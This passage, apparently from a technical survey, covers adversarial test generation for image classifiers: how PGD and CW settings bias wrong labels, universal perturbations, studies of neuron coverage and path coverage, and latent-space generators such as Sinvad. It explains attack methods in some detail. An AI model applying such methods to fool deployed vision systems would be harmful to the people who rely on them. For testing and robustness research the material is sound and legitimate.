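CW's size penalty usually keeps its changes small, unless the tester raises the confidence setting κ. The loss stops falling once a wrong class's raw score leads by κ. At κ = 0, the solver can stop as soon as the prediction changes. At κ = 20, it has to keep altering the image until the wrong class leads by 20 points, which corresponds to odds of about 485 million to one. Harel-Canada and colleagues set κ to 0, 20 and 40.

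This extra change isn't necessary to cause an error. Ozbulak and colleagues had a good reason to use κ = 20, because a mistake made by a wide margin is more likely to carry over to another model. A tester with only one model rarely needs such a wide margin. With κ = 0, however, an image that only just crosses the boundary may cross back when its pixel values are rounded to save the file. A small positive κ avoids this with little visible damage.

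Because CW doesn't cap the size of the change, it alters some seeds much more than others. A plot of the largest change in each image will often show a cluster of small values and a tail of large ones. The tail is mostly seeds that the model classified by a wide margin. These images can lower the suite's average naturalness, so it makes sense to set a limit in advance and count any seed whose change exceeds it as a failed attack.

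### The model under attack

The same attack can produce very different pictures on different models. Faint speckle rarely fools a model trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. An attack on such a model has to alter features that people also rely on, as it did with Bartoldson and colleagues' robust classifier.

Sharif and colleagues also attacked robust models trained by Madry and colleagues, which may partly explain why people made so many mistakes on the attacked photographs. We can't confirm this from the study because it included no ordinary model for comparison, and the program's deliberate changes to SSIM had a large effect of their own.

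Changes made against a robust model tend to have recognisable shapes, such as a darker muzzle or an extra edge along a wing, instead of even grain. A test suite built from these changes may well score better for naturalness, even if fewer of its labels still apply. After hardening a model, a team may therefore find that raters disagree with the labels more often.

Testers may also be tempted to raise the budget after a model is hardened. If the attack success rate drops from 95% to 25% at 8/255, they will probably consider trying 0.1. The larger budget brings the grain back along with the altered shapes, and it makes the new suite hard to compare with the old one.

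### The nearest wrong label

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so in practice it finds whichever one is easiest to reach. A linear classifier, which gives class j the score sⱼ = wⱼ · x + bⱼ, shows what "easiest" means. Moving the image towards class j closes the gap between its score and that of the correct class y at a rate of at most ‖wⱼ − w_y‖ per unit of L2 distance. The shortest distance to the boundary is therefore

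dⱼ = (s_y − sⱼ) / ‖wⱼ − w_y‖

Suppose the seed is a cat, "dog" scores 2 points below "cat", and "frog" scores 3 points below. If the weight difference has length 1 for "dog" and 3 for "frog", the distances are 2/1 = 2 and 3/3 = 1. An attack that looks for the smallest change therefore changes the label to "frog", although the model scored "dog" higher. For an attack with an L∞ limit, the distance is the score gap divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences.

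PGD doesn't search for the nearest boundary directly. With the usual training loss, its gradient is

Σ pⱼ (wⱼ − w_y), summed over the wrong classes

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j. In the example, if all other classes are negligible, "dog" has a probability of about 0.114 and "frog" about 0.042. Multiplied by the lengths of the weight differences, these give contributions of 0.114 and 0.126. If the two directions are at right angles, a straight move along this gradient crosses the frog boundary after 1.35 units and the dog boundary after 2.98. PGD also ends at "frog", by a slightly longer route.

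If the weight difference for "frog" is three times as long as for any other wrong class, "frog" is the nearest wrong label whenever its gap is less than three times the smallest other gap. That could be true of seeds from many classes, and most of the suite would then be inputs misclassified as "frog", even though no term in the objective favours that label.

A larger budget can change which label an attack favours. Suppose "dog" still has a gap of 2 and a length of 1, but "frog" now has a gap of 9 and a length of 3. The distances are 2 and 3, so "dog" is nearer. An attack that may move 2.5 units can only reach "dog". If it may move 10 units, it can put "dog" ahead by 10 − 2 = 8 points or "frog" ahead by 30 − 9 = 21. PGD will favour "frog", because it keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed. CW's confidence setting, κ, has a similar effect, because the required distance becomes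 (s_y − sⱼ + κ) / ‖wⱼ − w_y‖. Raising κ from 0 to 20 increases the distance to "dog" from 2 to 22, but the distance to "frog" only from 3 to about 9.7, so "frog" becomes nearer.

In the linear case, attacks with a small budget lead to labels that already scored high for the seed, while attacks with a large budget or a high κ lead to labels whose scores rise steeply, regardless of the seed. Neural networks are only roughly linear near a seed, and less so as the attack moves further away. An easy way to test whether a given network behaves like the linear case is to attack the same seeds at several budgets and compare the columns of the confusion matrices.

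### Labels that absorb many classes

In real networks, errors from many classes can end up in the same labels. The clearest evidence comes from universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model when added to almost any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built them with a program that goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change the model's prediction for an image, the program finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image over a boundary. It adds that change to the pattern and brings the total back within the size limit. With a limit of 10 grey levels, the resulting patterns changed the predictions for 78% to 94% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, depending on which of six networks was attacked.

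The program never specifies a target label, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues still found a pattern when they drew an arrow from each class to the label that GoogLeNet gave most of that class's altered images. The classes fell into separate groups, and most arrows within a group led to one label. They suggest that these "dominant" labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, but this remains a hypothesis. Steep scores, as in the frog example, would produce a similar pattern, and both explanations may be partly right.

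*FG-UAP* (2022) gave the model the perturbation alone as an input image, and the model assigned it the same label that it most often assigned to the altered images. The pattern seems to contain enough features of one class to outweigh those of the photograph underneath. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) supports this with measurements inside networks. It found that a perturbation makes the model certain of its answer at earlier layers than usual, and it attributes this to dominant features in the pattern. The paper used perturbations made for a chosen target label, so its result helps explain how such a pattern works, but not which labels an untargeted attack would favour.

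PGD and CW compute a new change for each seed, so they need not favour one label as strongly, but there is some reason to expect a milder version of the same effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest successful change for many separate images on a network called CaffeNet and found that the directions overlapped heavily. A random direction from the space spanned by the 100 most important ones fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, against about 10% for a completely random direction of the same size. Attacks on different seeds thus push in related directions, which may well lead to the same few labels.

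*Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) shows how extreme this concentration can be. Its attack applies a small filter, a grid of weights that combines each pixel with its neighbours, and adds the result to the picture. Warnecke and Rieck optimised a 5 × 5 filter on 1,000 images to make a ResNet-50 misclassify them, without choosing a target label, and then applied it to 5,000 other images. If the errors were spread evenly, each ImageNet label would receive 0.1% of them.

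| Strength of the change | Commonest wrong label | Share of errors | Share of the next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR 30, about the size of a full 8/255 change | Window screen | 39.1% | 1.6% |
| PSNR 20, about the size of a full 0.1 change | Swing | 20.1% | 10.4% |

The five most common labels at PSNR 30 also include "spider web", "harp" and "shopping basket". All three contain meshes or strings, so the filter probably adds fine lines that resemble them. None of the five is among the five most common at PSNR 20, so the favoured label depends on the attack's strength as well as the model.

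The weaker filter concentrated its errors more than the stronger one, the opposite of what the linear example would suggest for PGD. Warnecke and Rieck attribute this to a tighter limit leaving the filter less freedom. A shared filter has only a few dozen weights for all images, while PGD can choose thousands of values for each image, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a PGD suite's errors would be distributed. The preprint also has placeholders instead of the number of labels that appeared.

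Evenness can hide a dominant label when there are many classes. If "window screen" received 39.1% of the errors and the other 999 labels shared the rest equally, evenness would still be 0.71. ImageNet testers should measure the largest share directly, for instance with the dominance ratio in *FG-UAP*, which is the percentage of predictions that fall in the k most common labels.

### Classes that are hard to leave or hard to reach

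Some seeds resist an attack because of their class. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that one attack changed the prediction for 46% of images on VGG-16, but the rate was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. A resistant class can also make the outputs less even, because most of its own images are still assigned to it and images from other classes may be too.

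The choice of target label also affects how often an attack succeeds. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked seven networks trained on CIFAR100. On average, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time when the target was "bicycle" but only 40.5% when it was "road". The paper attributes this to some classes depending on colours or broad shapes that a small change can't easily imitate. The difference was far larger on ResNet (95.3% against 14.6%) than on ViT, a network of a different design (97.4% against 93.1%). It therefore depends partly on the network, so a team can't assume that the labels that are difficult to target on one model will also be difficult on another.

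This attack works without access to the model under test, which makes hard targets even harder to reach. PGD with full access would probably reach "road" more often. Even so, an untargeted attack will tend to produce few errors with a label like this, so the label's column in the confusion matrix will be almost empty off the diagonal. An empty column doesn't prove that the model never makes that mistake in ordinary use. The model may label a grey, rainy photograph "road" even if an attack with a small budget can't produce that error.

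### The pull of similar classes

Many attacked images end up in a class that resembles their own. Ozbulak and colleagues started with 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven models all classified correctly, made adversarial examples with PGD and CW on one model at a time, and collected the ones that other models also got wrong. In 71% of the 289,244 examples, the wrong label was already among the model's five most likely labels for the unaltered photograph. (The paper's text gives a count that would make this 75%, but its table has 71.1%, and the count is probably a misprint.)

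They also checked whether the wrong label belonged to the same broad group as the right one. A random wrong label is more likely to stay in the group when the group is large, so the last column below gives the share expected by chance.

| Group | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and their relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
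| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Cats, large and small | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Dogs have the highest percentage, but relative to chance the effect is much stronger among cats and crustaceans. *GSBA^K* (2025) presents an attack that uses only the model's scores. In a typical example of this effect, the attack made the model label a cicada as a "dragonfly", and the model's next four choices were cicada, fly, damselfly and lacewing.

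In the distance formula, the gap for a similar class is small. Its weights probably also resemble those of the correct class, which makes the weight difference smaller and the distance longer, but in these results the small gap seems to matter more. The evidence is weaker for a suite made and run on the same model. A change computed for one network acts partly like noise on another, and noise mostly moves an image into a class that was already close. An attack with direct access to the model can reach more distant classes.

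Errors between similar classes barely affect evenness. If a model swapped the CIFAR10 classes in pairs, such as cats with dogs and cars with lorries, evenness would still be 1. The confusion matrix would show these swaps as pairs of full cells on opposite sides of the diagonal. With hundreds of classes, a tester can make the pattern visible by placing related classes next to each other, so that the errors form blocks.

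Whether these errors are useful depends on the product. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds deserves the same weight as misreading a road sign. Of their 53,294 examples that started as images of dogs or their relatives, 45,089 were misclassified within that group. For an app that only has to recognise the group, the remaining 8,205, or about 15%, would count as failures. The app's team should merge the labels before calculating an attack success rate. Otherwise, most of the reported failures would be answers that its users would accept.

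For an app that identifies breeds, confusions between similar classes may be the most valuable errors in the suite, because the model probably makes them on ordinary photographs too. They also need the most careful labelling, because a change of 38 grey levels can easily hide the markings that distinguish two terrier breeds, and a rater who doesn't know the breeds can't tell whether the original label still applies.

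### Tracing a skewed suite to its cause

If a suite has one overfull column, the tester can separate some of these causes with a few extra runs. The simplest option is to attack the same seeds with a smaller budget, or with κ near 0. If the column then shrinks and the errors move to similar classes, the size of the change caused the excess.

If the dominant label's column stays full, the tester can add each perturbation to a plain grey image and run the model on the results. If the model gives most of them the dominant label, the perturbations contain features of that class, as in *FG-UAP*. The test needs random noise of the same size as a control, because some models give the same label to almost any grainy grey image. This method is less informative for PGD than for a universal perturbation, because a change fitted to one photograph may have little effect on a grey image.

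Attacking a second model, trained separately on the same data, shows whether the bias is specific to the first. Warnecke and Rieck's results show that the favoured label can change with the strength of the attack, so the strength should stay fixed in this comparison.

When an attack favours some classes, it makes sense to check any extra term in the objective before blaming PGD or CW. Harel-Canada and colleagues added a term that rewards neuron coverage, and this term can push predictions towards particular classes by itself. Repeating the attack on the same seeds with the term's weight set to zero gives a baseline for measuring its effect.

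## What happens when tests are generated to activate more neurons

Harel-Canada and colleagues added their extra term to PGD and CW to check an assumption behind several test generators that a test suite is better if it activates more of the network's neurons. They concluded that raising neuron coverage leads to fewer failures, less natural images and more biased predictions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

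### Neuron coverage and the generators that use it

Programmers often judge a test suite by the share of a program's lines that it runs, because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. Harel-Canada points out in the thesis that this measure fails for neural networks, where a single input often runs all the code. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, so in 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a unit that combines the outputs of the previous layer into one number, its activation.

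For each image, the program rescales the activations in a layer so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. A neuron counts as covered if its rescaled activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one image in the suite. For a suite T and a network with N neurons,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons that exceed t for some image in T) / N

Suppose a layer has five neurons and a suite has two images. The first image gives rescaled activations of 1, 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, and the second gives 0.2, 0, 1, 0.7 and 0.1. With t = 0.5, four of the five neurons exceed the threshold on at least one image, so coverage is 80%. With t = 0.75, only two do, so coverage is 40%. The formula in the 2020 paper has "for all images" where it should have "for some image". As written, it would give 0% at both thresholds, and coverage could never rise as a suite grew.

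Pei and colleagues built the measure into DeepXplore, which runs several similarly trained networks on the same picture. DeepXplore alters the picture, for example by changing the lighting, and looks for versions that fool at least one of the networks while activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It uses disagreement between the networks to detect errors, so it doesn't need human labels. DeepTest, from Tian and colleagues, needs only one network. It rotates, shifts or otherwise transforms frames from a car's camera and checks whether the predicted steering angle stays close to the original. DeepTest also uses coverage to guide its search, and Tian and colleagues found preliminary evidence that coverage rises with the number of defects found.

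### The 2020 experiment

Harel-Canada and colleagues wanted to raise coverage more systematically. Earlier work had found that standard attacks hardly change it, so they added a term to the attack's objective. For CW, this gives

minimise over δ:  α · L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σ KL( activations of layer l ‖ uniform )

where the sum runs over the chosen layers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when all neurons in a layer are equally active and grows as a few neurons dominate, so the term pulls every activation towards the layer's average. The weight λ sets how much this matters compared with fooling the model.

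They used eight networks. Four small ones classified MNIST digits, ResNet56 and DenseNet121 classified CIFAR10 photographs, and two versions of DAVE2 predicted steering angles from frames of the Udacity Self-Driving Car dataset. To count failures and score output balance for the steering networks, they divided the 50-degree range of angles into 25 intervals. Each test suite started with 100 images, split equally among the classes. They varied λ from 0 to 100,000, the layer the term targeted, the budget for PGD and the confidence setting for CW, which produced 2,095 suites. They measured each suite's coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

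At a threshold of 0.2, coverage rose by a relative average of 17%. The increases ranged from 4% on ResNet56 to 55% on FCNet10, a ten-layer MNIST network. A threshold of 0 left little room for improvement because unaltered images already covered about 95% or more of the neurons in four of the eight networks. On DAVE2, average coverage fell by 6% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 16% at 0.75.

Rescaling may explain some of the weaker results. If a layer of four neurons has activations in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.45. If an attack evens these out to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.05. But after rescaling, both sets become 1, 0, 0 and 0, so coverage stays at 25%. An attack can therefore satisfy the extra term almost completely without covering any more neurons.

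The term's cost in failures is much clearer.

| Weight λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success rate | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

A tester who adds this term to an attack should expect fewer successful attacks, although about 23% of all the suites still had an attack success rate of 100%. The decline doesn't prove that active neurons make a model harder to fool, because any additional goal competes with the attack's main one. At λ = 100,000, the label has little influence on the solver. A useful control would be a term of equal weight with an irrelevant goal, such as evening out the activations of an unrelated network. If attack success fell just as far, the cause would be the competition between goals.

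### What the correlations show

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with better test suites. They correlated coverage with attack success, naturalness (measured by the Inception Score and FID) and output balance (measured by evenness), and called a correlation strong if its absolute value was at least 0.7. Eight networks, four thresholds and two attacks gave 64 results for attack success and 64 for output balance. They did not measure naturalness for the MNIST networks, which left 32 results for each of the two image scores.

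The table counts the results in their published tables. Its last column averages the mean correlations that they give for each attack and threshold.

| Measure | Improves with coverage | Worsens with coverage | Strong improvement | Strong worsening | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 23 | 33 | 2 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 12 | 20 | 1 | 4 | −0.19 |
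| FID (lower is better) | 8 | 24 | 0 | 6 | +0.34 |
| Evenness | 39 | 21 | 3 | 2 | +0.13 |

Eight results for attack success and four for evenness are undefined, presumably because every suite in those groups had the same score.

Harel-Canada and colleagues emphasise that they rarely found a strong correlation in the hoped-for direction. They found one in 2 of 64 cases for attack success, 1 of 64 for naturalness and 3 of 64 for output balance. This is good evidence against using coverage as a substitute for any of the three, but weaker evidence that coverage does harm, because strong correlations in the opposite direction were also rare for attack success and output balance.

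The average correlation between coverage and attack success is practically zero, and its sign can depend on the threshold. On FCNet10 under CW, coverage correlated negatively with attack success rate at a threshold of 0 (−0.67) but positively at 0.2 (0.76). Both results come from the same suites, so a tester could reach opposite conclusions by changing the threshold, which has no obviously correct value.

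### Less natural images

The naturalness result is more consistent. Of the 64 correlations, 44 link higher coverage to less natural images, and ten of those are strong. Only one strong correlation goes the other way. The paper slightly overstates the result when it claims that more coverage invariably increases FID, because 8 of the 32 FID correlations are negative, though none of them is stronger than −0.31.

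The one strong exception is the Inception Score on DenseNet121 under CW, at 0.73. FID got slightly worse on the same suites at the same threshold. The Inception Score also rises with variety in the labels, so its improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the pictures looked better.

FID against the seeds mainly measures how far an attack moved the image features, so the correlations chiefly show that higher coverage went with larger changes. Part of this relationship may come from the attack settings, because the PGD correlations combine suites with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a larger budget probably raises both coverage and FID. The strongest correlations in the experiment, 0.97 and 0.96, come from the steering networks under PGD, where the mix of budgets could easily have had this effect. Calculating the correlation separately for each budget would show how much of it remains.

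*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) also links coverage to noise. It compared 10,000 ordinary CIFAR10 test photographs with noisy copies of only 100 of them, measuring how much coverage each set added to that of the training images at a threshold of 0.75. On a ResNet50, the ordinary photographs added 2.15%, 10,000 noisy copies added 2.52%, and 100,000 noisy copies added 4.54%. The order was the same on two other CIFAR10 networks. The differences between sets of equal size are small, but a generator guided by coverage would still select noisy copies of a few photographs over thousands of new ones.

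The white road scenes from DeepXplore and DeepTest show what can happen when a generator has no effective check on realism. Harel-Canada and colleagues produced them by running the published code of both tools, which kept each scene's original steering angle. Nobody can tell from a white rectangle which way the road bends, so a wrong angle on such an image isn't evidence of how the model drives. DeepXplore produced these images despite having constraints meant to keep them realistic. Brightness changes are a likely cause, since Riccio and Tonella found that such changes had made some of DeepXplore's digits unreadable.

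Coverage didn't perform well in these suites either. For DeepXplore, no strong correlation supported any of the three hoped-for benefits of coverage. For DeepTest, the only one that did was between coverage and output balance at a threshold of 0.5. However, the white images come from a fault in how the tools transform pictures. A generator could use the same coverage measure and reject every image whose pixels are nearly all at the maximum, so the white images are better evidence that generated images need checking than that neuron coverage is a poor measure.

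### Output balance and the digit 8

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage biases a model's predictions, but their correlations don't support this as a general rule. Of the correlations, 39 are positive and 21 are negative, and the average is slightly positive for both attacks at all four thresholds.

These positive correlations don't show that coverage improves balance either. If a test suite starts out balanced, failed attacks leave it that way, so anything that weakens the attack will tend to make the outputs more even. FCNet10 under CW is a clear example.

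| Coverage threshold | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with attack success | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with evenness | 0.77 | −0.70 | −0.76 | −0.02 |

On DenseNet121 under CW, at a threshold of 0, coverage has a correlation of −0.83 with attack success and 0.79 with evenness. Across the experiment, the two correlations have opposite signs in 33 of the 50 pairs where both are defined and nonzero. ResNet56 is the main exception, with the same sign in all eight of its pairs. Under CW at a threshold of 0.2, for example, its correlations are 0.59 and 0.45, so its high-coverage suites tended to have more successful attacks and more even predictions. Failed attacks can't explain that combination. Calculating evenness from the errors alone would separate the two effects, and the published code makes this possible.

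The claim of bias rests mainly on one further experiment. Images of different classes activate different numbers of neurons even before an attack, so Harel-Canada and colleagues suspected that an attack might raise coverage by making images look more like the class that activates the most. They took 100 MNIST images of each digit and ranked the digits by coverage at each of ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The digit 8 had the highest coverage, with an average rank of 2.1, while 9, 1 and 6 had the lowest, with average ranks of 7.4, 8.2 and 8.6.

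They tested the ranking on the suite whose score of 0.26 is probably a misprint. The suite began as 30 images of each digit that a network called Conv2DNet classified correctly. The attack with the extra term raised coverage by about 40%, and the network labelled 45% of the altered images "8". That is 135 of 300 images, of which at least 105 began as other digits. The labels "6", "1" and "9" were among the rarest, as expected from the ranking.

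The explanation is plausible because the ranking came before the attack and matched both ends of the result. But this is one suite on one network, with no comparison run at λ = 0. An "8" may be an easy wrong label for any attack on handwritten digits, since a few extra strokes turn a 3 into an 8. The result also isn't typical of Conv2DNet, where the correlation between evenness and coverage at a threshold of 0.2 was −0.02 under CW and 0.11 under PGD over all suites. An attack that rewards active neurons can produce a heavily skewed suite, but this experiment doesn't establish how often it will.

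### Rewarding each image or the whole suite

The extra term also differs from neuron coverage in a way that could make skewed outputs more likely. Coverage is measured over a whole test suite, and a neuron counts as covered once any image activates it. The extra term rewards each image separately for activating all neurons about equally, regardless of which neurons the other images have already covered.

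Harel-Canada and colleagues describe a network with one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single picture containing both objects covers both neurons, so a test suite could reach full coverage without showing a stop sign on an empty road. They argue that maximising coverage is therefore a poor goal, because n neurons that can each be on or off have 2ⁿ possible patterns, and coverage favours the one in which all are on. The objection is strongest when each image is rewarded for activating more neurons, since this pushes every image towards the same pattern. A generator that keeps an image only if it activates a neuron that no earlier image did would accept a vehicle on its own and a stop sign on its own.

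Yuan and colleagues ran generators of this second kind. Their program picks an image from a pool, transforms it at random (for example, by rotating it, blurring it, or changing its contrast or artistic style) and keeps the result if it raises coverage and the change stays within a size limit. The program makes at most 50 attempts per image and adds the images it keeps to the pool, so changes can accumulate. As a baseline, they kept random transformations without checking coverage or size.

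They tried several coverage measures, including their own, NLC (Neural Coverage). NLC measures how widely the activations of a layer's neurons, taken together, vary across the test suite. For a layer with m neurons, it is the average size of the entries in their m × m covariance matrix, and the program sums these averages over all layers.

| Images | What the program kept | Images that failed | FID | Labels among the errors | Evenness of errors |
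|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Everything | 4,730 of 10,000 | 186 | 10 | 0.75 |
| | Images that raised neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 177 | 10 | 0.94 |
| | Images that raised NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 168 | 10 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | Everything | 6,448 of 10,000 | 132 | 595 | 0.82 |
| | Images that raised neuron coverage | 3,309 of 4,157 | 99 | 672 | 0.91 |
| | Images that raised NLC | 9,975 of 10,000 | 99 | 732 | 0.88 |

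The evenness values fit entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of labels that received errors. In one of Yuan and colleagues' smaller runs, for example, five errors fell on four labels, which gives the reported 0.96. The values are too high to come from the formula the paper prints, which has a maximum of 0.23 for ten classes. For CIFAR10, the column is therefore ordinary evenness over the errors. For ImageNet, dividing by log 1000 instead gives about 0.76 for the baseline, 0.86 for neuron coverage and 0.84 for NLC.

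Plain neuron coverage produced a higher failure rate, a lower FID and more evenly spread errors than the baseline on both sets of images. This looks like the opposite of the 2020 result, and rewarding new activations across the whole suite may partly explain the difference. Once the program has kept enough images that the model labels "frog", another one is unlikely to activate any new neurons.

However, the baseline had no limit on the size of changes, which is a serious problem for this explanation. Heavily distorted pictures alone could have raised the baseline's FID and pushed its predictions towards a few labels. A fair baseline would apply the same limit and skip only the coverage check. The limit is also loose, since it lets each pixel change by up to 0.4 of the full range, more than the largest budget in the 2020 experiment. Yuan and colleagues judged naturalness with FID and the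 Inception Score instead of human raters, so some failures may be pictures that people couldn't recognise either. The 99.8% failure rate for NLC on ImageNet makes this more likely.

### Counting paths instead of neurons

Xie and colleagues designed *NPC*, a coverage measure, to respond to output balance. For each image, NPC traces the score of the predicted class back through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed to it. The most important neurons in each layer form the image's path. Within each predicted class, NPC groups the paths of the training images into clusters. A test image adds to coverage if its path differs from those in its cluster by an amount that no earlier test has produced.

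The study used the 2020 attack code to make suites of 100 and 500 images for four networks, then correlated evenness with several coverage measures. These results are for the version of path coverage that records which neurons are on the path.

| Network | Suites of 100 images | Suites of 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| SADL-1 (MNIST) | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| SADL-2 (CIFAR10) | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| VGG16 (CIFAR10) | −0.06 | 0.82 |
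| AlexNet (SVHN) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.87 |

In the suites of 100, the average correlation between plain neuron coverage and output balance ranged from −0.10 to 0.07, depending on the threshold. The 2020 tables also show little relationship between the two. In the suites of 500, all the correlations for plain neuron coverage are listed as zero, probably because coverage had reached its limit and no longer varied.

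The paper attributes the dependence on suite size to the fact that inputs in a small suite can all receive the same label but follow many different paths, which gives the suite high coverage and low evenness. A second version of path coverage, which records how active the neurons on the path are, did less well, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.91 in the suites of 500. The paper describes all of these correlations as strong. They average about 0.49, but the table lists their average as 0.893.

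Path coverage correlates with output balance partly because of how it is defined. Each cluster belongs to a predicted class, so a suite in which every prediction is "frog" can't add coverage in the clusters of the other nine classes. A tester who wants balanced outputs can calculate evenness directly from the predicted labels, without tracing any paths. Path coverage would be more useful if it could distinguish different errors that share a label, as the fault groups of Aghababaeyan and colleagues try to do, but a correlation with evenness doesn't show whether it can.

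### Are adversarial examples the right yardstick?

Yuan and colleagues also used adversarial examples to judge coverage measures. They argued that a good measure should score a set of successful PGD or CW images higher than the ordinary test set, because the adversarial images reveal more faults. Neuron coverage failed this check. On ResNet50, the test photographs added 2.15% to the coverage of the training images, while the PGD images added 1.43% and the CW images 0.90%. NLC passed, with scores of 1.0 for the photographs, 22.9 for the PGD images and 2.4 for the CW images.

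Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, reject the premise. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a crash covers far less code than a large suite that passes, and nobody considers this a defect of code coverage. Coverage describes how much of a system's behaviour the tests exercise, so a suite made entirely of attacked images may find many failures and still leave most normal behaviour untested. For functional testing, Kim and colleagues consider ordinary and borderline inputs at least as important as manipulated ones.

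They also argue that NLC isn't a proper coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two images give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more images with activations of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any image that would lower the score, but then the order of the images matters. The score ends at 100 if 10 and −10 come first, but at 62.5 if 5 and −5 do, because the program then keeps all four images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest NLC score was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR10 and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. The last layer also supplied more than 89% of the total in every case, so the total shows little about the other layers.

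Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the average of the covariance matrix with its determinant, which measures the volume that the activations fill. This wouldn't work for small test suites, for the same reason that FID's covariance matrix is unreliable with 100 images. With 100 images, the determinant would be exactly zero for any layer with 100 or more neurons.

Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that a good measure should give a lower score to a set of attacked images that don't fool the model than to the ordinary test set. To check whether such images reveal fewer faults, Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a CIFAR10 model. They perturbed the test images with an attack but kept the original predictions unchanged. The perturbed images exposed 46 of the faulty models and the unaltered images exposed 44, a difference too small to show that either set is better.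 The comparison also doesn't match the claim it is meant to refute, which concerned a perturbed set one-tenth the size of the test set. Still, the result suggests that an image near a decision boundary can be a useful test even if the current model gets it right, for instance when the team later retrains the model.

The objection to adversarial examples also applies to the 2020 experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, who treated the attack success rate as the defect detection rate. Their first result therefore concerns how easily an attack succeeds, and can't show whether test suites with more coverage reveal more faults on ordinary inputs. Aghababaeyan and colleagues came closer to answering that by counting groups of errors on unaltered images, and found no significant correlation with neuron coverage.

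Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures on test suites that grow by adding tests, so that each suite contains the previous one, and on several kinds of real or artificial faults. A team that already has a coverage-guided generator can run a simpler check by applying the same transformations and naturalness filter to the same seeds twice, keeping the images that raise coverage the first time and an equal number chosen at random the second time. If people find as many valid failures in the random set, spread over as many pairs of true and predicted classes, the team can drop the coverage calculation and use the computing time to generate more images.

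## Generating failing images that are natural and spread over the classes

An attack that can change any pixel tends to produce grainy images, so most generators of natural-looking tests restrict what the search can change. A tester can limit pixel changes by how visible they are, search only the images a generative model can produce, steer a diffusion model towards images that cause errors, or vary the parameters of a model of the object. None of these restrictions spreads the errors over the classes, so a separate step is needed to do that.

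### Limiting pixel changes by how visible they are

The smallest departure from PGD replaces the limit on each pixel with a limit on a perceptual distance such as LPIPS:

maximise over δ:  L(h(x + δ), y),  subject to LPIPS(x, x + δ) ≤ τ

where τ is the largest distance the tester accepts. The program can't enforce this limit by clipping each value, as PGD does with its own, but it can subtract a multiple of the distance from the objective and adjust that multiple until the image stays within τ. Every step also runs the image through a second network, which makes the attack slower than PGD but still cheap compared with the methods below.

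The image stays natural because it is the seed photograph with changes that are hard to see. A small τ also helps keep the label correct. But the attack can exploit weaknesses in LPIPS, so the tester needs people or a different metric to judge the results.

AdvGAN trains a network to produce the change for each seed, instead of optimising each change separately. According to Mzoughi and colleagues, the training rewards altered images that fool the classifier, stay visually close to the seed, and look real. A second network, called a discriminator, measures realism by learning to tell altered images from real ones. Because one network produces the changes for every seed, the classifier's errors may concentrate on a few labels, as they did with Warnecke and Rieck's shared filter.

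### Searching a latent space with Sinvad

Sinvad alters an image's compressed code instead of its pixels. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) builds it on a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of network that DAIV and SelfOracle use to validate images. For MNIST, the encoder E compresses each image to a latent vector of 400 numbers. The images stay natural because a vector close to that of a real digit usually decodes to something like a digit, whereas random pixel values look like static.

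For a seed i₀ and a new image i, the search minimises

f(i) = ∞ if the model gives i and i₀ the same label, and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise

An image that doesn't change the prediction is therefore worthless, and among those that do, the closest to the seed wins. The program minimises f with a genetic algorithm:

1. It encodes the seed as a vector R and adds random noise to copies of R to make a population.
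2. It decodes every vector, runs the model on the images and computes f.
3. It keeps the vectors with the lowest f and combines pairs of them, taking the first part from one and the rest from the other.
4. It adds a little noise to the new vectors and resets some entries to their values in R, which helps to remove changes that the error doesn't need.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 and returns the best image.

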